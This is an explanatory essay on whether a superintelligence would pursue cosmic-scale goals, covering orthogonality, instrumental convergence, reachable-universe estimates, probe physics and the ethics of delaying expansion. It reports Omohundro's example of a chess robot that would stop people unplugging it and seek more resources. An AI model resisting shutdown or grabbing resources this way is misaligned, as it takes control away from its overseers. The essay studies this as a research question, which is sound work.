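# Superintelligent Goals on a Cosmic Scale and the Value of Expanding into Space

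## What is being judged: local and cosmic goals

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work. Philosophers and AI researchers have asked what such an agent would do with the matter and energy of space, and whether anyone should welcome the result. Both answers depend on whether goals are local or cosmic. A local goal depends only on a limited region, period or quantity of resources. A cosmic goal is one that resources anywhere within the agent's reach would help advance.

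Suppose one superintelligence has the task of keeping a single city well, with clean water, safe streets and healthy residents, and another has the task of making as many happy lives as possible. If each gained a second star, the first wouldn't need it to run the city, which already runs on a sliver of the sunlight that falls on Earth. At most, it might hold the star in reserve or use its power to protect the city. The second would start building habitats around the star and filling them. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposed that an average star could sustain about ten billion biological humans. On that figure, each additional star would allow ten billion more happy lives.

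### Goals and the means to them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. A woman who saves for a train ticket to see her sister wants the visit for its own sake and the ticket only as a means, so she would not buy the ticket if her sister came to her. Any interest the city keeper has in a second star is also instrumental.

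*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a final goal as one to which an agent tailors everything else it does. The commentary notes that Bostrom's argument relies on the possibility of stable, overwhelming final goals. Few people have such a goal, which is one reason to be careful when reasoning from human cases.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, much as a locksmith and a burglar may know the same things about locks but have different aims. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes intelligence to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. On that definition, a brilliant mind could care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom allows some exceptions, since a very simple system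 might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence whichever goal they liked. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. Even this version implies that both the city's keeper and the maker of happy lives are possible.

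Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file one for its own sake, but people with all sorts of ambitions do it because not filing causes trouble that would interfere with nearly any ambition.

The idea goes back to *The basic AI drives*, in which the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to win chess games. The robot can't win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power would help it play, so it also has a reason to get more and to get the money to buy it. Omohundro adds that such systems will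 have a motive to go to space, because most resources are there.

A thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis. The first is that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but concern for other people, fairness and the law would keep Thorstad from robbing a bank even with no risk of being caught. Similarly, a second star might be useful to the city's keeper, but the keeper might still leave it alone if the keeper also cared about something that taking the star would spoil.

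### Local in space, in time and in quantity

The city keeper's goal is local in space. The keeper values nothing outside the city for its own sake, but it may want to keep improving the city for as long as the city stands.

A goal is local in time if it ends at a set time. An agent that must keep the city well until the end of next year can gain nothing from the nearest other star, whose light takes more than four years to arrive. A discount differs from a deadline because an agent that values each year slightly less than the one before never reaches a date after which the future is worth nothing. Bostrom argues that even an exponential discount need not stop expansion, because it reduces the present value of the resources used to launch a later probe by the same factor as the present value of whatever that probe would bring in.

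Finally, a goal can be local in quantity, when a modest amount of resources satisfies it fully or nearly so. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call such values "resource-satiable". They imagine a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every human being. A world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size could pay for that with 5 percent of its output, and the other 95 percent would not need to be spent on the goal. They suggest that most people's appetite for power is similar, in that most would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of none.

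These features can occur separately. Bostrom's example goal, "make 32 paperclips", is limited in quantity but not in place, since the paperclips could be in any galaxy. A local goal also doesn't guarantee that an agent stays on its own planet. Bostrom points out that an agent that cared only about its own planet could still use distant resources to plan better for the planet and to defend it, and that the paperclip maker could keep recounting its 32 paperclips indefinitely if recounting had no downside for it.

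### Three value functions

Three formulas capture most of these differences. Let R be the resources in use, measured in stars, and U the value they produce.

- **Linear:** U = R. Each further star is worth as much as the last. The maker of happy lives is close to this.
- **Bounded:** U = R/(R + k). Each further star is worth less than the last, and the total approaches 1 without ever reaching it. The constant k is the quantity of resources that yields half of the maximum.
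- **One region only:** U = R_A, where R_A counts only the resources that serve the goal inside a region A. This is the city's keeper. A star outside A counts for nothing unless the agent can use it to improve something inside.

In the table, k is one star, and only the first star is inside the region. The last row is the upper end of Bostrom and colleagues' range for the number of stars that self-copying probes from Earth could reach.

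| Stars in use | Linear | Bounded (k = 1) | One region only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | just under 1 | 1 |

The numbers matter only for how they change down each column. Each column's scale is arbitrary, so a 2 in one column is not "more" than a 0.67 in another.

The shape of the function also affects which gambles an agent accepts. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an agent for whom money has diminishing value, which might take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the gamble were instead a coin flip between all 10²⁰ stars and none, the linear agent would turn down any sure offer of less than half the stars. The bounded agent in the table values the flip at just under 0.5, so it would accept a single guaranteed star instead.

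Under a bounded goal, value can still rise almost in proportion to resources. When R is much smaller than k, the bounded formula is almost exactly R/k. If k were 10²² stars, the last of the 10²⁰ reachable stars would still be worth about 98 percent as much as the first. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* describes another case, in which the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, including whatever distant civilisations have made of their own parts of it. If X, the resources already producing value elsewhere, is much larger than R, adding R raises U by roughly Rk/(X + k)², which is again proportional to R. A bounded goal is therefore easy to satisfy with the resources in reach only if the ceiling is low and applies to the difference that the agent itself makes.

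The choice between these functions greatly affects how we rate a good future. Forethought estimates that a civilisation from Earth could affect about 20 billion galaxies. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible outcome. If k is one star, the same society would achieve almost the maximum value.

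### What an agent would want and what is worth wanting

*Risk-Averse AIs* uses U to represent an AI system's preferences and predict what the system will choose. In *No Easy Eutopia*, the value function represents how a moral view ranks possible futures. Because the mathematics is much the same, it is easy to confuse predicting what a superintelligence would want with evaluating what is worth wanting.

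Whether a superintelligence would expand into space and whether that expansion would be good are separate questions. A proof that a superintelligence would cover every reachable galaxy with machines calculating digits of pi would give nobody a reason to think the digits worth having. Or suppose that happy lives are good without limit, so that a future with more galaxies full of them is always better. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a superintelligence could understand the argument for that conclusion and still have counting grains of sand as its goal.

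A moral realist, someone who thinks there are objective facts about right and wrong, might object that any mind intelligent enough may come to see those facts and be moved by them. If so, the right evaluation of goals would also be a good prediction of what such a mind would pursue. One reply draws on David Hume, who held that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire. Bostrom's own reply doesn't depend on Hume's view. Even if moral facts exist and move everyone who fully understands them, an agent might be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty full understanding takes. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly around his indifference. This shows that a clever agent without moral motivation is possible, but not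 how likely real development is to produce one.

The two questions are connected in one way, through the agent's designers, who may try to build in cosmic goals if they think those goals are worth having. If they succeed, their evaluation becomes the best available prediction of the agent's goals.

### Waste and stakes

Longtermism is the evaluative view that effects on the far future are among the most important features of what we do now. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends a stronger version, on which impact on the far future, meaning the time from perhaps a century from now onward, is the most important feature of our actions today. Neither version depends on leaving Earth. The paper cites an estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity stays on this planet and lasts about a million years, which is more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive.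 If humanity settles the Milky Way, the estimate rises to 10³⁶, even without digital minds. A longtermist therefore has plenty to care about even if humanity never leaves Earth, but under the linear function nearly all of the value lies in space.

An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential. How much potential is lost depends on the value function used to measure it. If humanity lived happily on Earth until the planet became uninhabitable and never left, it would have lost almost all of its potential under the linear function, though someone who cares only about what happens on Earth might see no loss.

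Writers on expansion often use one phrase for two different losses. The EA Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste* proposes using "astronomical waste" for the value lost because expansion is delayed, and "astronomical stakes" for the value lost if a good expansion never happens. Usage has not followed this proposal consistently. For example, EA Global (2015), a conference series, titled a talk by Bostrom "Astronomical stakes" but described it as being about the costs of delay.

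An agent that reaches a star ten years late loses far less of the star's light than one that never arrives, because the star may shine for billions of years. A decade's delay loses perhaps a billionth of all attainable value, according to the EA Forum. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade loses a thousandth in expectation, which is a million times as much. Bostrom (2003) therefore recommends safety over speed, even though he calculates that the loss from delay is vast in absolute terms.

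The judgments are in order, because each depends on earlier ones. The first is how much of the universe a civilisation from Earth could reach, which sets the maximum R. We can then use a value function to estimate how much that R is worth and how much would be lost through delay or failure. The next judgment is whether a superintelligence would want those resources, and what scope its builders should give its goals if they can shape them. Any such agent would start from Earth, so we then have to consider whether the planet will survive. After that, we can assess what harms expansion might spread, whether it is better than preserving what is already here, and on what terms it should go ahead.

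## Estimating how much of the universe is within reach

The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a probe leaving now could ever reach. It is much smaller than the part of the universe we can see, because the expansion of space is speeding up. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates that nothing that leaves Earth from now on will ever affect more than 5 percent of the galaxies we can observe today.

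### Why acceleration limits travel

The expansion of the universe doesn't pull apart things that gravity holds together, so the Milky Way and its 54 companions in the Local Group will stay together. But the distance from the Local Group to everything else is growing, like the distance between marks on a stretching rubber band. A galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast.

The expansion of space does not by itself put anything out of reach. An ant walking along a rubber band will eventually reach the far end even if someone pulls that end away at a constant speed much faster than the ant walks. But if the band keeps doubling in length at regular intervals, the ant may never arrive.

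It helps to measure distances on a map of the universe as it is today, with every galaxy at a fixed point. As space stretches, each light year that a beam of light crosses covers a smaller piece of this map. Let a(t) be the factor by which distances have grown by time t, so that a is 1 today. Light covers c/a(t) of map distance per unit of time, where c is the speed of light, and its total reach is

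D = ∫ c/a(t) dt, from now to the infinite future.

The standard model of cosmology attributes the acceleration to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space at a constant density. Distances will eventually double about every 12 billion years. If they already did, light would cross about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years and half the previous distance in each 12 billion years after that. The total would never pass 17.3 billion light years. The universe has not yet reached this steady doubling, and Ord's full calculation gives a limit of 16.5 billion light years. A sphere of that radius contains about 20 billion galaxies.

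Galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away are already receding faster than light, including some inside the sphere. Light from Earth can still reach these nearer ones, because the space behind the light is also expanding and carries it forward.

The reachable radius shrinks by about one light year for each year that launch is delayed. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02 percent of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20 percent. In about 150 billion years, only the Local Group would remain within reach. These proportions are similar for any travel speed above 2 percent of light speed, so a civilisation that expects to build better probes has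 good reason to wait. Ord calculates that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the probes faster by one part in 5 billion.

Speed matters much more than the launch date. A probe that maintains a tenth of light speed gets only a tenth as far as light, so the sphere it can reach holds a thousandth of the matter.

A coasting probe moves more slowly relative to each successive galaxy it passes, because those galaxies are receding from its starting point. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that a probe launched at half of light speed and then left to coast would travel about 4 billion light years. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, reports that the same probe would get 86 percent farther if it stopped every billion years to refuel and accelerate again. That would bring more than six times as many galaxies within reach.

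All these figures depend on dark energy staying constant. If it weakened enough for the universe's expansion to stop accelerating, the limit on how far anyone could travel would disappear, although most matter might decay before anyone arrived. If it grew stronger, expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and atoms. In March 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy is weakening, but the evidence fell short of the usual standard for a discovery. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), a blog post on the mechanics of settlement, still uses the standard cosmological model and warns that new physics could change its conclusions dramatically.

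### How probes could get there

Armstrong and Sandberg describe how a civilisation could use the resources of one solar system to launch probes to every galaxy within range. They restrict themselves to known physics, but assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature and to automate any task.

The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and throw the material into orbit, where other machines turn it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury to speed up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured energy reaches the planet, that a tenth of this goes into lifting material, that half the planet is usable, and that each batch takes five years to process. Under these assumptions, growth is exponential, and the machines finish dismantling Mercury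 after 31 years, removing most of it in the last four. The Sun emits enough energy in about 80 minutes to pull Mercury apart against its own gravity, so energy is not the obstacle.

The result is a Dyson swarm, a set of collectors around a star that captures most of its light. The swarm powers fixed launchers, such as guns that accelerate projectiles with magnetic coils, so the probes don't need to carry fuel for departure.

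Each craft is a von Neumann probe, which builds copies of itself from material it finds. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the self-copying part weighs 30 grams. They point out that an acorn can weigh as little as one gram, yet it uses sunlight to build an oak, which produces more acorns. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980. On arrival, the probe lands on an asteroid or planet, builds a new swarm and launches it to the other stars in its galaxy. Because the first probes fly directly to each galaxy, two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star.

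Stopping is harder than starting, because the probe has to bring its own fuel for that. The rocket equation gives the mass it needs at launch:

m₀ = m₁ × exp(artanh(v/c) / u)

Here m₁ is the mass that arrives, v is the speed the probe has to lose, and u is the effective speed of the exhaust as a fraction of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg take u to be about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for antimatter. To stop a 30-gram payload, a fission probe travelling at 50 percent of light speed needs a launch mass of 31 tonnes. A fusion probe at 80 percent needs 14 tonnes, and an antimatter probe at 99 percent needs about 3 kilograms. The mass grows so steeply with speed that a fission probe at 99 percent would have to be heavier than Jupiter.

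With 30-gram payloads, the swarm could power the whole launch in half an hour to six hours, depending on the type of rocket. With 500-tonne payloads, it would need about 900 to 11,400 years. A million years of delay puts only 0.02 percent of the galaxies out of reach, so even the longest of these times is trivial, and the conclusion doesn't depend on making the probes tiny.

The Sun's output, the energy needed to dismantle Mercury, the energy of a moving probe and the rocket equation all come from known physics. The estimate also assumes machines that nobody has built, including a device that copies itself from raw rock, a launcher that can accelerate a probe to half of light speed, and a spacecraft that still works after a billion years. The fission rocket would have to achieve 90 percent of its theoretical efficiency, whereas current reactor designs could achieve a little over half.

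### Limits from dust and fuel

Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust the weakest points of their design. At 99 percent of light speed, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to survive is exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous particles. For the farthest galaxies this comes to about 31, which they round up to 40. Because the formula is exponential, dust ten times as dense would raise the number to more than 700 trillion.

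In MIRI's interview *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* (2014), Sandberg argues that dust between galaxies must be thin because it doesn't hide distant galaxies from our telescopes. Dust is much thicker in parts of the Milky Way's disc, so probes might need to start from staging points outside the disc, which would add little time to the journey.

Heavier probes can survive faster collisions. Sandberg estimates the speed at which a grain would carry enough energy to break every chemical bond in a probe. For a grain of 2.5 micrograms, that speed is about 13 percent of light speed for a bare 30-gram probe and 91 percent for a 5-kilogram one. Such grains would put no practical limit on the speed of a 15-tonne fusion probe. Inside a galaxy, gas is also a problem. At 87 percent of light speed, it would strike the probe as a beam of protons more than thirty times as intense as sunlight at Earth.

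Fuel also limits how fast probes can travel. If a civilisation makes a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, their maximum speed is c√(1 − f²). It could launch half its mass at 87 percent of light speed, but only 14 percent at 99 percent. A civilisation with plenty of material could accept launching the smaller fraction. It is more doubtful whether a probe light enough to stop could also survive the dust at 99 percent of light speed.

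### How many stars

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that probes could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at 50 percent of light speed and 2 × 10²⁰ at 99 percent. *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives 4 × 10²⁰. Ord gives between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars for the whole region reachable at light speed.

The total mass of stars provides a check on these figures. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) puts the mass of all stars reachable at 99 percent of light speed at 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms. At Ord's average of half the Sun's mass per star, that would be about 1.9 × 10²⁰ stars, very close to Bostrom's number. Extending the same density to everything reachable at light speed gives roughly 4 × 10²⁰ stars, the same as Arbital's figure. Even the lower end of Ord's range therefore looks too high by a factor of nearly three.

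Estimates of the number of reachable galaxies also depend on whether faint galaxies are included. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and find about 116 million within range at 50 percent of light speed, 762 million at 80 percent and 4.1 billion at 99 percent. Ord's 20 billion also includes many faint ones. Adding faint galaxies raises the number of galaxies much more than the number of stars.

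A star count is also an imperfect measure of resources. Stars make up less than 1 percent of the matter within range. About 98 percent is dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread very thinly between galaxies. A star radiates less than 0.1 percent of its mass as light over its lifetime, whereas matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy. A civilisation that could exploit this would get more than fifty times as much energy from each star as it could with a Dyson swarm.

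### Colonies that can never call home

A civilisation could settle most of these galaxies only by losing contact with them. The physicist S. Jay Olson treats the light-speed limit as a travel budget of about 16.6 billion light years. A probe that travels a distance R at a fraction v of light speed uses up R/v of the budget, because light could have gone that far in the same time. Each signal between the colony and home uses up another R. According to Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, the farthest colony that can still send one signal home is therefore at

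R₁ = 16.6 billion light years × v/(1 + v).

The share of the settled volume beyond R₁ is 1 − 1/(1 + v)³. At 26 percent of light speed, half of the final civilisation can never send a signal home. The share rises to 70 percent at half of light speed and approaches seven-eighths near light speed. Faster expansion raises the share by adding distant colonies, founded too late for their signals to reach home, without cutting off any that would otherwise have stayed in touch.

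Nearby colonies could exchange many more messages than distant ones. Colonies in the Milky Way could exchange about 2,770 messages with colonies in NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, but only about 70 with colonies in the Perseus–Pisces supercluster.

Anything beyond R₁ is useless to an agent with a local goal, such as the keeper of a single city, because neither material nor information can get back from there. Olson concludes that such an agent would presumably stop expanding at R₁, which leaves it at most an eighth of the reachable universe.

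An agent that wanted all its resources in one place would have to move them before the expansion of the universe carried them away. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that if the matter itself served as fuel, 35 percent of the mass within reach would arrive in the ideal case. The share falls to 7.7 percent after accounting for the expansion of space during the outward journey. That would still be about 2,700 times the mass of the supercluster where it was gathered. If dark matter and diffuse gas turn out to be unusable, the yield drops by another two orders of magnitude, and energy losses reduce it further.

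One reason to gather matter is to save it for later, when space will be colder and erasing a bit of information will take less energy. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation could get up to 10³⁰ times as much computation from the same energy by waiting more than a trillion years. On that estimate, a single supercluster used then would yield more computation than the whole reachable universe used now. Ord treats the figure as an upper bound, because hardware may never work reliably at such low temperatures, and mentions that other physicists have questioned the strategy.

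### Other civilisations

The estimates so far assume that no one else is expanding. If probes are as easy to launch as Armstrong and Sandberg suggest, others could have sent them long ago. Probes that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies, yet we see no sign of any. This is a larger version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no evidence of intelligent life when it seems likely to be common.

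In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the paradox comes from multiplying single best guesses for quantities that are uncertain by many orders of magnitude, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. When they use the full range of uncertainty instead, they find a 39 to 85 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. If we are, the estimates of how much of the universe is within reach need little or no reduction for rival civilizations.

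Hanson, Martin, McCarter and Paulson (2021) reach a much lower estimate in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They argue that humanity has appeared surprisingly early, since some stars will shine for trillions of years and most advanced life should arise later. They explain this by proposing that "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly and prevent new ones from arising in their territory, will soon fill the universe and leave no room for later ones. In their model, each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and even the upper figure is less than a six-hundredth of Ord's 20 billion. The argument depends on humanity being early. If planets around the longest-lived stars are poor places for life, our timing needs no special explanation.

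Rival civilisations could reduce the volume we can settle even if they were very far away. Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, models two civilisations that expand at the same speed, each keeping every galaxy it reaches first. If we saw another civilisation begin to expand 3 billion light years away and launched our own probes at once, Olson's formula implies that we could settle about 35 percent of the volume otherwise available to us if both sides travelled at half the speed of light. That share falls to 6 percent at 90 percent of light speed and 0.6 percent at 99 percent. Faster travel reduces our share because the rivals' probes would follow closely behind the light that first revealed them. The absolute volume we could settle peaks when both sides travel at roughly three-quarters of light speed.

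Distance from rivals offers surprisingly little protection. Olson finds that, over a wide range of speeds, our final volume would be less than twice as large if rivals were 8 billion light years away as it would be if they were just outside our supercluster.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The low estimate assumes that no probe can travel between galaxies. This would be the case, for example, if probes could not exceed about 0.2 percent of light speed, the speed needed to escape the Milky Way from Earth's position. Even the Milky Way might not be completely settled. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2020) finds that fairly slow ships could settle the whole galaxy, but that some suitable systems would be empty at any given time if settlements tended to die out. Machines that can get what they need from asteroids would face this problem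 less than settlers who need a suitable planet.

The middle and high estimates assume probes that coast at 50 and 99 percent of light speed. The last column shows the effect of rivals as common as Hanson and colleagues suggest, assuming 20 to 50 billion stars per galaxy.

| Estimate | Farthest that probes can go | Galaxies | Stars without rivals | Stars with grabby rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The Milky Way | 1 | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | Little changed |
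| Middle | 4 billion light years | 116 million | 6 × 10¹⁸ | About 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ |
| High | 13 billion light years | 4.1 billion | 2 × 10²⁰ | About 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ |

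## Working out what delay or failure would cost

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* estimates how many potential lives are lost with each second of delay in expanding into space, and how long a delay would be worth accepting for a given reduction in existential risk.

### Lives lost per second

Bostrom's calculation covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He leaves out everything beyond it because another civilisation is more likely to settle part of a larger region before anyone from Earth arrives.

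| Step | Biological people | Simulated minds |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star at any moment | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ |
| People in the supercluster at any moment | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Potential lives lost per century of delay | 10²³ | 10³⁸ |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²⁸ |

The number of simulated minds per star is a computer's operations per second divided by a human brain's. Bostrom cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer running on one star's power could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and assumes that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ or fewer. If a life lasts about a century, the number of lives per century in the supercluster would equal the number of people it holds at any moment. Dividing that number by the 3.2 billion seconds in a century gives the last row, which Bostrom rounds to "over 10¹³" and "about 10²⁹".

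A one-second delay pushes back the whole history of settlement, but the stars still burn out on the same date, so the supercluster spends one second less at full population. The loss consists of people who could have lived and never will, rather than deaths during the delay.

The two columns differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, and the larger figure matters only if simulated minds would have experiences. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on the larger figure, because the smaller one, thirty trillion lives a second, already exceeds what any charity could hope to save. Someone who wanted to create as many good lives as possible might therefore conclude that nothing matters more than getting into space quickly.

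### Trading delay against risk

That conclusion ignores the chance of never getting there. Let V be the value of the whole future if settlement succeeds, and let L be the fraction of V that each year of delay removes. A delay of d years costs about V × L × d, while raising the chance of success by Δp gains V × Δp. The two balance when

d = Δp / L.

Bostrom states that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The paper doesn't show the calculation, but it says that galaxies last for billions of years. If their stars were useful for just one billion years, each year of delay would waste a billionth of the total, and a one-percentage-point reduction in risk would be worth exactly 10 million years of delay. A longer useful life would make the figure higher.

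The exchange rate is different if we count galaxies instead of years. Ord's rounded figure is that one in 5 billion galaxies moves out of reach each year, so one percentage point is worth about 50 million years of delay.

These figures differ because the 10 million years reflects lost time in which a civilisation could have used its stars, while the 50 million years reflects territory it could never reach. A real delay would cause both losses, so we should add the two yearly rates. The table does this for three assumptions about how long the stars remain useful, assuming a civilisation would get equal value from each year.

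| Useful life of the stars | One point of risk, counting lost time only | Counting lost galaxies as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 8 million years |
| 10 billion years | 100 million years | 33 million years |
| 100 trillion years | 1 trillion years | 50 million years |

The EA Forum's estimate that a decade of delay loses a billionth of all value matches the middle row before the lost galaxies are added. If probes could never leave the Milky Way, waiting would lose no galaxies, and only the middle column would apply.

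All these figures support Bostrom's conclusion that safety matters more than speed. No policy could plausibly delay settlement by millions of years, so even a tiny reduction in existential risk would justify any realistic delay. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by two billionths.

The risk of catastrophe during a delay therefore usually matters more than the galaxies lost to it. If the chance of a catastrophe unrelated to the delayed technology is 0.01 percent a year, the expected loss from one more year of exposure is about 500,000 times the loss of galaxies in that year. Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning should favour a delay only if it reduces total risk, including the risk that accumulates during the delay.

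### The moral premises

The calculation rests on three moral premises. The first is that adding good lives makes the world better, even if the people living them would otherwise never have existed. The second is that value adds up, so a happy life counts for no less when many other happy people exist. The third is that a life counts equally whenever it takes place. Bostrom also assumes that the future lives would be worth living, reasoning that a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally decent conditions.

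Together, the premises fit the total view in population ethics, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing. They don't require wellbeing to consist of pleasure, and Bostrom argues that the conclusion also follows if the good includes relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty. It can hold even if some goods, such as diversity, stop growing with population, as long as a significant part of the good continues to add up.

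Bostrom says that the argument also holds with some discounting of the future, but the length of delay that a given reduction in risk justifies is very sensitive to the discount rate. If we value each year 1 percent less than the year before, a year's delay removes about 1 percent of the future's present value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies only one year of delay. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, it justifies ten years. Safety might still matter more than speed, but no longer millions of times more.

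If there is a low ceiling on value, extinction still loses nearly everything, so safety remains much more important than speed. But the reason no longer has much to do with space.

### If only existing people count

The total view's most controversial premise is that creating happy people is good in itself. On a person-affecting view, we have obligations to people who exist or will exist anyway, but no reason to create more people for their own sake, so an empty galaxy is no loss to anyone.

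In practice, a person-affecting view comes close to counting only people alive now. Bostrom points out that almost anything we do with large effects on the future also changes who is born, if only because different sperm fertilise different eggs. Two policies would therefore usually lead to two different sets of future people, and neither set would be better off under the other policy.

If none of those people will live to see space settled, extinction matters because it cuts their lives short. In 2003, Bostrom put the loss at about 40 years for each of six billion people. That loss is terrible but comparable in size to the losses from poverty and disease, so existential risk would be one major concern among several.

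The calculation changes if some people alive now might live long enough to benefit. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of this below 1 percent. If extra years and greater mental powers kept their value without limit, even a 1 percent chance could be worth an enormous amount to them. But they would have to survive until then, so anyone who held this view would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the certainty that people will die waiting.

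Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through this trade-off. The simplest version compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People now have about 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, they could expect 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

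(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success extended the average remaining life only to 60 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure is a break-even point for average lifespan, and many people would reject a gamble anywhere near it. As Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The comparison with never launching also leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

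In Bostrom's timing models, people face a 1-in-40 chance of death each year until launch, while safety research gradually reduces the risk of disaster. They therefore lose about 2.5 percent of what they stand to gain by waiting a year, and cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies about five months of delay. On the total view, the same cut justified a delay of about 50 million years.

The best delay in these models is often a few months or a few years. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because fast progress soon removes the need to wait, while with negligible progress waiting achieves little. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most once they have the system itself to study, so he favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off generally shortens the best delay, because the old and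 the sick have less time left to live.

Bostrom presents the paper as an analysis of one moral perspective and warns that it doesn't by itself imply any policy. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads it as mostly a case for rushing, and calls such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. By Bostrom's own numbers, how long to wait depends heavily on the perspective, and someone who gives substantial weight to future generations has a reason to wait much longer than the person-affecting models recommend.

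### If the benefits of survival fade

The exchange rate assumes that a civilisation that survives the present danger can enjoy the universe for billions of years. Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, considers the case where later events are likely to wipe out the benefit of surviving.

A philanthropist has $1 million to spend. Tarsney estimates that spending it on public health in poor countries would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life, and treats this as one unit of value. The alternative is to spend it on preventing existential catastrophes, whose expected value in the same units is

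EV = p × ∫ [v_E + v_S × n(st)] × e^(−rt) dt.

The integral starts a thousand years from now, when Tarsney assumes that interstellar settlement begins. The parameters are as follows:

- **p** is the amount by which the money raises the chance that civilisation survives until then. Tarsney supposes that all human labour over the thousand years could raise the chance by one percentage point. Since $1 million buys two trillionths of that labour, p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.
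- **v_E** is the value produced on Earth each year. Tarsney uses 600,000 units, equal to six billion years of healthy life.
- **v_S** is the yearly value per settled star. Tarsney uses 30,000 units, enough for 300 million people.
- **n(st)** is the number of stars within reach after t years of settlement at speed s, which Tarsney sets at a tenth of light speed.
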